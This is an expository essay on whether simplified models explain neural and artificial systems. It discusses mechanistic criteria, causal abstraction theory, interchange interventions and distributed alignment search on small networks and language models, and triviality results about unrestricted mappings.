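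If the first proposal is right, $P$ summarises the activity of many cells that affect the response, so the equation describes the circuit more coarsely. If the second is right, the equation, read this way, gets the circuit's organisation wrong. It still predicts how the cell responds to new combinations of stripes, but not how it responds to interventions on the neighbours. $M$ succeeds and fails in the same way when it stands in for $M^*$.

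### Explaining why a design works

Chirimuuta's other example, the Gabor model, belongs to a different category. It gives a receptive field the shape of a wave that fades out on both sides. Along one dimension, the formula is

$$g(x) = e^{-x^2/4s^2} \cos(2\pi f x)$$

where $s$ determines the size of the field, and $f$ is the number of stripes per degree of visual angle that excites it most.

The physicist Dennis Gabor showed in 1946 that a signal can't be precise about both position and frequency, and John Daugman extended his result to visual receptive fields in 1985. If $\Delta x$ measures how widely a receptive field spreads across the scene, and $\Delta f$ measures the range of stripe frequencies it responds to, then

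$$\Delta x\, \Delta f \geq \frac{1}{4\pi} \approx 0.08$$

A receptive field with a spread of half a degree must respond to frequencies with a spread of at least 0.16 stripes per degree, and halving the field's spread doubles that minimum. Suitable pairs of Gabor functions come as close to this limit as possible.

This lets us answer what-if questions that we could not answer with a curve fitted to recordings. If the receptive fields had sharp edges, they would be less selective for the width of stripes, or would have to cover a larger area. If an animal needed more precise information about position, it would have to give up some information about frequency. Chirimuuta argues that the model explains why the cells have these receptive fields, although nothing in the formula stands for a synapse or a type of cell.

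Chirimuuta seems to be right that this is an explanation, but it doesn't explain causally how the cells respond. The inequality is a mathematical fact, so nobody can intervene on it or use it to predict what would happen if a drug blocked some of the cell's inputs. A mechanist could add that efficiency explains the shape of the receptive fields only if evolution or learning tends to produce efficient ones. That would be a causal explanation of how the cells came to be this way, and she does compare efficient coding explanations with evolutionary ones. The example is therefore a problem for the claim that all explanations in neuroscience are mechanistic, but not for the narrower claim about how a system's inner workings produce its behaviour.

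Egan's *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* describes a broader family of explanations with a similar structure. The theorist first specifies a mathematical function that part of the brain computes, then explains how computing it helps the organism in its normal environment. For instance, Shimon Ullman's 1979 theory of how we see the shape of moving objects posits a system that takes three views of four points that don't all lie in one plane and works out the only rigid shape that fits all three views. This usually gives the right answer because most of the objects that move around us are rigid. The same computation would be of little use in an environment where most moving objects changed shape, even if the neurons worked perfectly.

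Here too, Egan is partly explaining why a method succeeds, and she relies mostly on facts about geometry and the environment. But she also claims that the brain really computes the function. She contrasts it with the planets, which don't compute anything even though Kepler's laws describe their motion. So her explanations depend partly on what happens inside the system, and it is fair to ask what in the brain has to match them.

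### When only the whole network matches

Egan's most detailed case is the control of eye position. Between rapid movements our eyes stay still, and people can hold them in almost any position for 20 seconds or more in complete darkness. The brain apparently remembers where the eyes are pointing. In Sebastian Seung's model, a network in the brainstem does this by integration, which means that it adds up the eyes' velocity $v$ over time:

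$$E(t) = E(0) + \int_0^t v(u)\, du$$

If the eyes start at the centre and move 10 degrees to the right, 4 to the left and 3 to the right, the stored position is 9 degrees to the right.

Every unit in the network connects to every other unit, and any of them can receive the incoming signals. The state of the whole network represents eye position, and no single unit or smaller group of units does. The network's stable states form a line, and each point on the line corresponds to one position of the eyes. Egan argues that the model therefore fails 3M, because a whole network is not a component of itself.

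But clause (a) also mentions activities and organisational features, and the state of a network is plausibly one of these. Egan anticipates this reply and argues that if collective states count, 3M demands only that the brain realise the function somehow, which nobody denies. This underestimates the demand. The network must have a line of stable states in the same order as the eye positions, and moving its state a certain distance along the line must move the eyes by the corresponding amount. An experimenter could find that a network doesn't work like this. If the network does work like this, the model's single variable for eye position summarises the joint activity of many cells, and the model and the network differ in level of detail.

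The function still leaves out a lot that matters for control. Suppose activity in the network would die away in about a tenth of a second if the cells didn't keep exciting one another. In a simplified model where feedback restores a fraction $w$ of the activity, the memory lasts about $0.1/(1-w)$ seconds. It lasts one second if $w$ is 0.9 and 20 seconds if $w$ is 0.995. A small reduction in the feedback should therefore make the eyes drift. We can't derive this from the integral, which describes a perfect memory.

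Egan accepts that a full explanation of cognition includes the neural mechanism, but she denies that the mechanism is what makes the mathematical description explanatory. One of her reasons is that only the mathematical description lets us talk about mistakes. If someone reaches for a cup and misses, the explanation may be that their motor system miscalculated the path from hand to cup, and a purely physical description cannot describe anything as a miscalculation. This is an advantage of the mathematical description, but the explanation of the miss also seems to be causal, because it implies that the hand would have reached the cup if the system had calculated correctly. For this to be true, some state of the brain has to carry the result of the calculation and guide the hand, even if that state is spread over many cells.

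### Components that stand for nothing in the brain

In *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, Weiskopf discusses models that, unlike the integrator and the canonical neuron, have elements their makers know to be fictional. He argues that cognitive models can explain even though their elements often match no particular part of the brain, and he distinguishes three kinds of mismatch.

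One of them, which he calls functional abstraction, is to divide a system into parts according to what they do, even if those parts don't match the anatomical ones. ALCOVE, a model of how people sort objects into categories, compares a new object with remembered examples and gives more weight to some dimensions than others. Suppose the new object differs by one unit in colour from a remembered member of category A, and by one unit in shape from a remembered member of category B. In a simple version of the model, similarity is $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the difference multiplied by the weight on that dimension. With a weight of 0.8 on colour and 0.2 on shape, the similarities are 0.45 and 0.82, so the model puts the new object in B about 65% of the time. If we swap the weights, this falls to 35%.

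There may be no place in the brain where attention changes these weights. Weiskopf argues that the weights still pass Craver's own tests for real parts. Their properties are stable, several independent methods can detect their effects, they operate in healthy people, and experimenters can change them, for example by rewarding people for sorting objects correctly. If Weiskopf is right, attention in ALCOVE is a coarse variable that corresponds to something widely distributed in the brain, and the model can explain causally without differing from the brain in organisation.

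Reification, another of Weiskopf's categories, means treating something complicated as if it were a single thing. A model of reading by Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter contains a limited quantity called activation, which the reader uses up in understanding a sentence. This quantity corresponds to a mixture of resources, including neurotransmitters, the brain's energy supply and the connections between regions. One variable could stand for them all if a shortage of any of them impaired reading in the same way. But if damaged connections mainly affected long sentences, while a shortage of neurotransmitters slowed all reading, the model would be wrong about the effect of at least one of these interventions.

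The hardest examples for a mechanist involve fictionalization, in which modellers include a component that they know doesn't exist. JIM, a model by John Hummel and Irving Biederman, recognises objects from line drawings by breaking them down into simple solids such as cones and bricks. It makes the units for each solid fire at the same time to keep track of which features belong together, so that it doesn't confuse a cone on a brick with a brick on a cone. Special links synchronise the units, and signals travel along these links at infinite speed. Hummel and Biederman admit that this is wrong, but add that recognising objects doesn't require anything so fast.

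We could replace the infinite speed with a high one, much as we could restore the true speed of the fast variables in a neuron. Removing the links themselves is harder. Weiskopf says the brain certainly has no high-speed fibres whose only purpose is to synchronise cells, but he points out that distant regions do synchronise somehow. He thinks the links capture this fact and that the model loses nothing of interest by including them.

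JIM can answer some causal questions about the brain but not others. If synchrony binds features together in the brain, JIM can explain why disrupting it would make people confuse the parts of an object. This explanation concerns what happens after the units have synchronised, so it doesn't depend on the fictional links that synchronise them, the wrongly organised part of the model. JIM can't explain how the units come to synchronise, and its predictions about cutting the links don't apply to anything in the brain. The links stand in for an unknown cause, and they add to the explanation only the claim that such a cause exists.

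Weiskopf argues more generally that cognitive models explain because researchers can intervene on them. ALCOVE runs on a computer, so researchers can change its inputs, adjust its settings or damage it and see what happens. But they could do the same with a model of the solar system built from Ptolemy's circles. Being able to intervene on a model shows that it makes predictions about interventions, but not that those predictions are true of the target, which is what matters.

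A model that only leaves things out can also mislead. Figdor, in *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, compares such models to a free tourist map, which omits most of a town but shows correctly where the main sights are. She is criticising *The Brain Abstracted*, a later book in which Chirimuuta is much more sceptical about what we can learn from computational models. Chirimuuta replies that the details these models omit, such as the anatomy of brain cells and the chemicals that alter how the cells work, are known to matter for cognition. If a chemical changes how strongly one cell affects another, a model that omits the chemical may be right about their connection in one condition and wrong in another.

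### Several models for one mechanism

Mechanists often reply to such cases by calling the models mechanism sketches, incomplete descriptions that later research will fill in. Weiskopf objects that filling in a cognitive model may only produce a more detailed description of functions. Mark Povich has defended the reply for JIM and ALCOVE. He argues that even if some of their variables match nothing in the mechanism, the models as wholes suggest and constrain hypotheses about it.

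Hochstein thinks this makes mechanistic explanation too easy. Any accurate description of a system's inputs and outputs rules out some mechanisms, especially if it includes how long the system takes, and even a false model can help researchers rule out hypotheses. If ruling things out were enough, almost every model of the brain would be a mechanistic explanation. But he also rejects the opposite standard, which almost no model in neuroscience meets. It requires a single model to describe a mechanism's parts, operations and organisation in enough detail for people to control it.

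Hochstein proposes that a mechanistic explanation usually consists of several models. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations describe the currents behind a neuron's electrical pulse but not the structures that carry them. The fluid mosaic model of 1972 describes how proteins and fats are arranged in the cell's membrane but not how the currents change over time. Researchers later got much better measurements of the currents by recording from single channels, but learned little about the structures from them. Physiology textbooks therefore often print several representations of the pulse side by side. Hochstein argues that these representations explain the pulse together, though none does so alone.

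In her exchange with Figdor, Chirimuuta argues that we can have partial theories of the brain but not one unified theory. She says that people can't make sense of relationships in more than about ten dimensions, and that the brain activity involved in a task outside the laboratory probably has more than this. Figdor doubts that a theory has to be understandable to explain. Her doubt has some force on the interventionist account, because a model too complicated for anyone to understand could still give correct answers about what would happen if things were different.

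Hochstein's proposal makes it easier to defend models that fail 3M individually. A mechanist can accept the proposal and apply 3M to the whole set of models, asking whether together they match the relevant parts and causal relations. But some of the models contradict one another, as when one treats neurons as points with no size and another depends on their shape. Hochstein accepts these contradictions, but people who use such a set need to know which claims in each model to take seriously, and the models don't contain this information.

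A set of models can also have gaps that are easy to miss. Suppose we want to know how changing the fats in a neuron's membrane would affect the current through its sodium channels. The fluid mosaic model includes the fats and the Hodgkin-Huxley equations include the current, but neither includes both. Together they can answer the question only if someone works out how a change in the variables of one model affects the variables of the other.

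## Causal abstraction: when a simpler model keeps the causal structure

Whether two models can describe the same system depends on the mapping between them, which matches states of one model to values of the other's variables. A bad mapping can ruin a causal model. Doctors once thought that total cholesterol in the blood affected the risk of heart disease, and researchers tested this with diets that changed the total. Some found that raising it increased the risk, and others found the opposite. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, trace the contradiction to the choice of variable. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL, which increases the risk, and HDL, which reduces it. A diet that raises LDL by ten units and a diet that raises HDL by ten units have the same effect on the total but opposite effects on the risk, so raising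 total cholesterol by ten units has no single, well-defined effect on heart disease.

### Two routes to the same result

Rubenstein and colleagues define a condition that excludes such variables. Let $L$ be a detailed causal model and $H$ a simpler one. The mapping $\tau$ takes states of $L$ to states of $H$, and a second rule, $\omega$, takes interventions on $L$ to interventions on $H$. Write $\mathrm{Run}(L_i)$ for the state that $L$ reaches after intervention $i$. Then $H$ is an exact transformation of $L$ if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

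$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

The left side is the result of intervening on the detailed model, described in the simpler model's terms. The right side is the result of the matching intervention on the simpler model. Both must be the same state. The cholesterol model fails because the two diets count as one intervention on the right but have different results on the left.

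Every intervention on $H$ that we want to discuss must also match at least one on $L$, so that the simpler model describes only experiments that someone could perform. And if one intervention on $L$ does everything another does and more, its counterpart on $H$ must do at least everything the other's counterpart does. Rubenstein and colleagues stated all this for models with random influences, where the two routes must lead to the same probabilities. The equation above is a later version for models without randomness.

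Averaging can be a harmless way to group variables, as in a case that Rubenstein and colleagues discuss and Beckers and Halpern (2018) restate in *Abstracting Causal Models*. Suppose one group of variables affects another linearly, and we only ever intervene on a whole group at once. A model of the two groups' averages is then an exact transformation if every variable in the first group has the same total effect on the second. For example, suppose two neurons feed a brain region, and raising the activity of either by one unit raises the region's summed activity by three. A given change in the neurons' average activity then has the same effect on that sum whichever neuron changed. If one neuron had a total effect of five and the other of one, the effect of a rise in their average would be ambiguous, like that of a rise in total cholesterol.

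### Closing the loopholes

Beckers and Halpern argue that exact transformation is too permissive, because it can hold between models that differ in important ways. One reason is that different models can match under particular probabilities. Suppose $Y$ copies $X$ when a fair coin lands heads and takes the opposite value when it lands tails. Then $Y$ is 1 half the time whatever value we give $X$, just as in a model where $Y$ depends only on the coin. The two models agree on every probability when the coin is fair, but not when it is biased. Beckers and Halpern therefore require the models to agree whatever the probabilities of chance events like the coin flip.

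The other reason is that modellers are free to choose $\omega$ and the interventions it covers. If we cover only interventions on the inputs, $M$ is an exact transformation of $M^*$. Suppose $\tau$ keeps the inputs and the output as they are, and computes $B_1$ from $D_1$ and $B_2$ from $\mathrm{eq}(D_1, D_2)$. Both routes then lead to the same state for all 16 inputs, because we have left out interventions that force $D_1$ to a value.

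Beckers and Halpern close this loophole by deriving $\omega$ from $\tau$. An intervention on $L$ matches an intervention on $H$ only if the states compatible with the first map onto exactly the states compatible with the second. Under the mapping just described, forcing $D_1$ to 0 matches forcing $B_1$ to 0. Only forcing $B_1$ to 0 can change the output, so the two routes disagree. Strong abstraction, as they define it, also requires every intervention on $H$ to have a match in $L$, so $M$ can't be defended by excluding this intervention.

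That last demand can be too strict. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, ask what it would mean to change the temperature of an ideal gas while holding its pressure and volume constant. The gas law has a variable for each quantity, but the intervention may not make sense.

The most useful kind of strong abstraction, in Beckers and Halpern's view, is constructive abstraction, which *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, a 2026 theory paper, calls "perhaps the paradigmatic" notion. It has three ingredients:

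- a partition of the detailed model's variables into non-overlapping cells, one for each variable of the simpler model, plus a cell for variables that the simpler model ignores
- for each cell except the last, a map from the values of its variables to the values of the corresponding simpler variable
- the requirement that these maps together make the simpler model an exact transformation of the detailed one.

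The mapping from $M^*$ to $M$ isn't of this kind, because it uses $D_1$ twice, once for each comparison. Beckers and Halpern's example of a harmless grouping is an election with 99 voters and two advertisements. The simpler model sorts the voters into three groups whose members respond to the advertisements in the same way, and replaces the individual votes with each group's total. Changing one person's vote has no counterpart in the simpler model, because interventions on a constructive abstraction have to fix whole cells and one vote is only part of a group's total.

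### A network that implements the first circuit

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) brought these definitions to artificial neural networks, where the detailed variables are the activities of units. Geiger and colleagues, who introduced $M$ and $M^*$, also describe a small network of which $M$ is a constructive abstraction. It has the four inputs $A_1$ to $A_4$, two layers of four units each, and an output. The units use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The first layer is

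$$p_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(A_1 - A_2), \quad p_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(A_2 - A_1), \quad q_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(A_3 - A_4), \quad q_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(A_4 - A_3)$$

If the two shapes match, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both 0. If they differ, one of these units is 1. The sum $D = p_1 + p_2$ is therefore the absolute difference within the first pair, and $E = q_1 + q_2$ is the absolute difference within the second. The four units of the next layer have the values $\mathrm{ReLU}(D - E)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(E - D)$, $D$ and $E$. The output unit adds the first two, which gives $|D - E|$, and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

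$$Y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|D - E| - 0.99(D + E)\big)$$

An output of 0 means that the two pairs have the same relation. The input 1, 0, 1, 1 gives $D = 1$ and $E = 0$, so $Y$ is 0.01, which means the relations differ. The input 1, 0, 0, 1 gives $D = E = 1$, which makes the quantity in brackets $-1.98$. $Y$ is therefore 0, which is correct because neither pair matches. If the network subtracted all of $D + E$, the output would always be 0.

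To get $M$ from this network, we put $p_1$ and $p_2$ in the cell for $B_1$ and set $B_1 = 1$ when they are equal. We do the same with $q_1$ and $q_2$ for $B_2$. $C$ is 1 when $Y$ is 0. We put the second layer in the cell that $M$ ignores.

We can check this with an interchange intervention, which sets an internal variable to the value it would have had on a different input. We use 1, 1, 0, 1 as the base input and 1, 0, 1, 1 as the source of the new value. On the source input, $p_1$ is 1 and $p_2$ is 0. We then run the network on the base input while holding these two units at those values. $D$ changes from 0 to 1 and $E$ is still 1, so the output falls from 0.01 to 0, and the network's answer becomes "same". In $M$, the source input gives $B_1 = 0$, and forcing $B_1$ to 0 on the base input changes $C$ from 0 to 1, which also means "same". The network's answer is "different" on both inputs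 without an intervention, so the new answer can't be copied from the source.

The second layer is sensitive to the first only through $D$ and $E$, and on any input each of these is 0 or 1. Four cases therefore cover every interchange intervention on the pairs:

| $D$ | $E$ | Network's output | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | $C$ in $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (same) | 1 | 1 | 1 (same) |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 (different) | 0 | 1 | 0 (different) |
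| 0 | 1 | 0.01 (different) | 1 | 0 | 0 (different) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 (same) | 0 | 0 | 1 (same) |

But an experimenter could set $p_1$ and $p_2$ both to 1, which no input does. The units would be equal, so $B_1$ would seem to be 1, and if the faces also matched, $M$ would predict "same". But $D$ would be 2 and the output 0.02, which means "different". Geiger and colleagues avoid this failure by letting the maps be undefined for some values, so constructive abstraction covers only what can happen inside the network on some input. This is a limitation if the target is a brain, because damage or a drug could produce patterns of activity that no stimulus does.

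*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that any such simplification breaks down into three steps. We first drop some variables and connect their causes directly to their effects, as we did with the second layer. We then merge each group of variables into one, so that $p_1$ and $p_2$ become a single variable with the values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Finally, we merge values, counting both (1, 0) and (0, 1) as "the shapes differ". This loses the information about which shape was the square, but nothing later in the network depends on it.

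Losing such information can improve an explanation, as with the expanding gas. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. If a bird pecks at anything red, it is misleading to say that the bird pecked at a target because the target was crimson.

### Finding the variables in a trained network

People designed the ReLU network so that each comparison would have its own units, but training doesn't usually produce such a tidy arrangement. Each unit typically receives a weighted sum of all the units in the previous layer, so a pattern spread across many units can be as easy to use as the activity of one. Several variables can share the same units, and then no partition of the units will separate them.

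The solution is a translation, a reversible re-description of the network in new variables, which we make before grouping anything. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes whether two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1. Its middle units contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

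$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \quad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The network outputs "yes" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive, and its output is always correct. The natural simple model has one variable for each input, but matching these variables with $h_1$ and $h_2$ doesn't preserve the effect of every intervention. Take the base input (0, 1) and the source input (1, 1). In the simple model, setting the first variable to its value on the source makes both variables 1, so the output should become "yes". In the network, setting $h_1$ to its source value of 0.60 while $h_2$ stays at 0.94 gives a sum of 1.54. This is below 1.8, so the output is still "no".

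If we rotate the middle layer back by 20 degrees before intervening, the new coordinates are $x_1$ and $x_2$. Replacing the first with its value on the source gives (1, 1), and rotating this forward again gives $h_1 = 0.60$ and $h_2 = 1.28$. Their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "yes". The simple model was right about the network, but its variables correspond to directions in the space of activity, not to individual units.

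Researchers don't know the right rotation for a real network in advance, so Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, finds one by trial and error. Researchers choose a layer and decide how many rotated dimensions each variable may occupy. They run the network on a base and a source input, rotate both patterns of activity, copy the chosen dimensions from the source to the base, rotate back and let the network finish. They then compare its answer with the simple model's answer after the matching intervention. An automatic procedure adjusts the rotation to reduce mismatches, while the network's weights stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as including another set of dimensions for activity that doesn't affect behaviour, much like the cell of ignored variables.

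Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that had learned the pair-comparison task from examples. Each object was a random list of numbers, and the networks answered perfectly even for new objects. The simple model was $M$, generalised to more than two kinds of object. One test used the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer. With the best rotation, the network agreed with the model on 100% of interchange interventions when each comparison could occupy eight dimensions, and on 88% when each could occupy only one. Chance is 50%, because there are two possible answers. A search over groups of neighbouring units, without a rotation, reached 60%, and matching the variables with the units closest to the learned directions reached 73%.

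In the third layer, no rotation did much better than chance, presumably because the network had already combined the two comparisons. A rival model, with a single variable for the identity of the first object, also solves the task perfectly, but its alignment with the network did not get far above chance in any layer. This is good evidence that predicting the right outputs isn't enough for a model to pass the test.

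The scores call for some caution, however, because they are the best of three attempts and come from the same interventions that the researchers used to find the rotation. Geiger and colleagues also searched networks with random weights, which answered at chance. In small ones, no rotation helped. But when the middle layer was vastly larger than the input, the search found rotations that raised the score, because a large random network has so many directions that some will behave the right way by chance. The networks that reached 99 or 100% were small, so this probably doesn't undermine the result, but the same score would mean less for a very large network.

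A perfect score also doesn't establish what the network stores. In a second experiment, BERT, an early language model, had to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car." Geiger and colleagues' simple model had one variable for the relation between the two words and another for whether the sentences contained a negation, and after a rotation it scored 100%. But they could then split the dimensions for the relation into parts that encoded the individual words, with scores of 97 or 98%. So the network had stored the two words, and the relation was a coarser description of them. The same test on the networks that compared shapes scored at chance, which suggests that those networks had discarded the objects and kept only whether they matched.

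*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to Alpaca, a larger language model. Its main technical change is that the search also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. Researchers previously had to find that number by hand.

### Which operations count as interventions

Rotating, replacing one coordinate and rotating back changes several units at once, and their new values depend partly on their old ones, so it isn't an intervention in the plain sense. Rewiring $D_2$ in $M^*$ is another operation of this kind, so anyone who accepts rotations but rejects the rewiring needs a reason.

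In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues propose that a set of operations counts as a set of interventions if it follows the same two rules as setting variables. Operations on different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second operation on the same variable must erase the effect of the first. Fixing one digit of a number satisfies both rules, because we can fix the tens and the units in either order, and fixing the tens again overrides the first fix. Flipping a variable between 0 and 1 breaks the second rule, because two flips restore the original value.

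These rules can't exclude the re-description that turns $M^*$ into $M$, because every reversible re-description yields operations that obey them. Allowing only rotations would exclude it, because $\mathrm{eq}(D_1, D_2)$ isn't a weighted sum of $D_1$ and $D_2$. But this restriction needs its own justification, and without any restriction almost every algorithm for a task fits almost every network that performs it.

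### When the match is only approximate

Outside small examples, a simpler model rarely matches its target perfectly. Beckers and colleagues discuss a climate model that reduces thousands of measurements of wind and sea temperature across the Pacific to two variables, one for the wind pattern and one for the temperature pattern. One value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño, the periodic warming of the ocean. The model's predictions are useful but slightly wrong, because wind patterns with the same value don't have exactly the same effect.

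Measuring how good such an approximation is requires three choices, which Geiger and colleagues set out in *Causal Abstraction*: how to measure the distance between the results of the two routes, how much weight to give each intervention, and how to combine the distances into one number. Beckers and colleagues take the largest error, so their measure puts a limit on the worst case. Most work on neural networks uses an average.

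The standard average is interchange-intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the simpler model give the same output. The percentages above are scores on this measure. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a score of 1 for every variable indicates that all possible interventions have the same effect in both. This is true only if "possible" means that some input produces the values being set. The ReLU network scores 1, yet $M$ incorrectly predicts what happens when $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both 1.

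Scores below 1 are harder to interpret. If we match $B_1$ with $D_1$ and try every pair of base and source inputs, $M$ scores 50% as a model of $M^*$. In half of these pairs, the source has the same value of $B_1$ as the base, so the intervention changes nothing in either circuit and the two agree. In the other half, $M$ is always wrong. A score of 50% can therefore mean that a model is wrong about every intervention that should have made a difference.

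A high score can hide the same error on a smaller scale. For example, a hypothetical network compares pairs drawn from 20 equally common shapes, one of which is a star, and gives the right answer for every input. For most inputs it works as $M$ does, by comparing each pair and then comparing the results. But when the first shape is a star, it looks up the answer in a table of all possible combinations. It still computes whether the first pair matches, but doesn't use the result. For every first shape, the first pair matches in half of the inputs.

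We now test $B_1$ with random base and source inputs. In 95% of cases the base input doesn't begin with a star, and $M$ is always right. In the other 5%, $M$ is right only when the source has the same value of $B_1$ as the base, which is half the time. The score is

$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.975$$

$M$ has the wrong organisation for inputs that begin with a star, and for those inputs it is wrong every time the intervention should change the answer. The score makes this look like a little noise in an excellent approximation. If half the inputs began with a star, the score would fall to 75%, even though the network itself would be the same.

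The largest error would reveal the problem immediately, because it would be at its maximum. But it would also be at its maximum for a network that went wrong on a single pair of inputs out of millions, so it doesn't distinguish a systematic difference in organisation from an isolated fault. A better test is to leave out the interventions that should change nothing and calculate a separate score for each kind of input. $M$ would then score 100% for 19 of the shapes and 0% for the star. But researchers would have to think of sorting the inputs by their first shape, and the average doesn't indicate that they should.

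## When the mapping is so free that too many models fit

If researchers can map a target to a model however they like, the model can pass a test of causal abstraction because of the mapping they chose, whatever the target is like. Philosophers discussed this problem long before anyone searched neural networks for algorithms. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, on a simple view of what it means to run a program, ordinary objects run any program we like, and John Searle argued something similar in 1992. Philosophers call these triviality arguments because, if they succeed, it is true but uninformative to say that the brain runs a certain program.

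On the simple view, an object runs a program if we can pair its states with the program's states so that the object goes through the program's states in the right order. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B, and a stone warming in the sun is at 20, 21, 22 and 23 degrees in four successive minutes. If we let A mean "20 or 22 degrees" and B mean "21 or 23 degrees", the stone has run the program. The same method works for any other program with four steps, because the stone is never in the same state twice.

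This mapping covers only what actually happened, not what the stone would have done if its state had been different, and it treats each state of the program as a single unit. David Chalmers replied in 1996 with a stricter account. As Geiger and colleagues describe it, the program's state has several components, each component must correspond to a part of the object, and the causal relations among the parts must mirror those in the program. To run circuit $M$, a stone would need one part for each comparison and another that responded to both, and nothing suggests that stones have such parts.

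Constructive abstraction also gives each variable its own group of parts, so it meets Chalmers's demand. But researchers who study trained networks usually re-describe a layer in new variables before they group anything, and this can supply parts the target seemed to lack.

### Turning one circuit into the other

$M^*$ has no unit for the second comparison, $B_2$, but we can recover it from $D_1$, the idle unit for the first comparison, and $D_2$, which holds the answer. The translation keeps the inputs and the output as they are and re-describes these two units:

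$$B_1 = D_1, \quad B_2 = \mathrm{eq}(D_1, D_2)$$

The translation is reversible, since $D_2 = \mathrm{eq}(B_1, B_2)$.

We can use this equation to work out what each intervention on $M$ means for $M^*$. Setting $B_1$ to 0 makes $D_2$ equal to $\mathrm{eq}(0, B_2)$, which is 1 when the second pair differs. This intervention therefore amounts to the rewiring of $D_2$ described earlier. The other cases follow in the same way.

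| Intervention on $M$ | $D_1$ in $M^*$ | $D_2$ in $M^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| $B_1$ set to 0 | fixed at 0 | 1 if the second pair differs |
| $B_1$ set to 1 | fixed at 1 | 1 if the second pair matches |
| $B_2$ set to 0 | as before | 1 if the first pair differs |
| $B_2$ set to 1 | as before | 1 if the first pair matches |

After each of these operations, $M^*$ gives the same output as $M$ on all 16 inputs. The operations also combine as interventions should. Setting $B_1$ to 0 and $B_2$ to 1, in either order, leaves $D_2$ fixed at 0.

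Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that $M^*$ does run $M$, in a minimal sense of running a program. With this mapping, $M$ can be used to answer every what-if question about its own variables correctly and to control $M^*$ perfectly, and they think a pure interventionist can hardly ask for more. They know that many people feel strongly that $M^*$ does not run $M$. They think this feeling is about explanation, and that the claim that $M^*$ runs $M$ can be true without explaining much.

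Damaging $D_1$ shows how the translation handles the difference between the circuits. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, $D_1$ is 1 and $D_2$ is 0, so $B_1$ is 1 and $B_2$ is 0. If we force $D_1$ to 0 and change nothing else, $B_1$ becomes 0 and $B_2$ becomes $\mathrm{eq}(0, 0) = 1$. In $M$'s terms, both comparisons have flipped, the two changes cancel, and the output stays at 0. This is correct, but we had to know that forcing $D_1$ doesn't change $D_2$, which is a fact about $M^*$ that $M$ doesn't contain. Someone who knew only $M$, and that $D_1$ holds the first comparison, would expect the output to flip.

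According to $M$, the output unit combines the two comparisons, but the last column of the table also shows that nothing in $M^*$ does this. When we set $B_1$ to 0, we work out $\mathrm{eq}(0, B_2)$ ourselves and build the result into $D_2$, and the circuit merely copies it to the output. In the small ReLU network that implements $M$, by contrast, we changed two units in the first layer, and the network's own second layer combined them with the other pair. This may not settle what "running" means, but it gives critics of $M$ a definite objection, namely that the mapping performs a step that the model attributes to the target.

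### Any algorithm in any network

The same trick works on a much larger scale. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted mappings, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
2. Two different inputs never produce exactly the same activity in any layer.
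3. For every layer and every possible answer, some pattern of activity in that layer leads the network to give that answer.
4. The network is large enough for each of the algorithm's variables to have a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The mapping must be reversible, treat each layer separately, and leave the inputs and output as they are. The theorem covers interventions that set variables to values they would take on some input, possibly after other such interventions.

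A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a network solves the pair-comparison task and has a layer with three units, and we number the 16 inputs from 1 to 16. Each input produces a different pattern of activity in that layer, so we can choose new coordinates in which input 5 becomes (5, 5, 5), input 12 becomes (12, 12, 12), and so on. The first coordinate stands for $B_1$, and we read it as 1 if the input with that number has a matching first pair. The second coordinate stands for $B_2$ in the same way, and the third is the spare. Because each coordinate identifies the whole input, we could read any other variable from it just as easily.

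Now we set $B_1$ on input 5 to its value on input 12. The description becomes (12, 5, 5), which no input produces, so we can choose which network state it describes. We work out $M$'s answer from the first pair of input 12 and the second pair of input 5, and pick a state from which the network gives that answer. Inputs produce only 16 of the $16^3 = 4096$ possible descriptions, and we assign the other 4080 in the same way. We never run out of states, because if one pattern of activity leads clearly to an answer, so do the infinitely many patterns very close to it.

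The mapping is then a table with $M$'s answers written into it. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting, in which a rule fits known cases so closely that it fails on others. Geiger and colleagues see the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, since it probably applies to every causal account of computation that philosophers have offered, including Chalmers's. They also suggest a more optimistic reading, in which the proof shows how to control a network with any suitable algorithm. This control seems rather limited, though, because anyone who can write an arbitrary state into a network can already make it give whatever answer they want.

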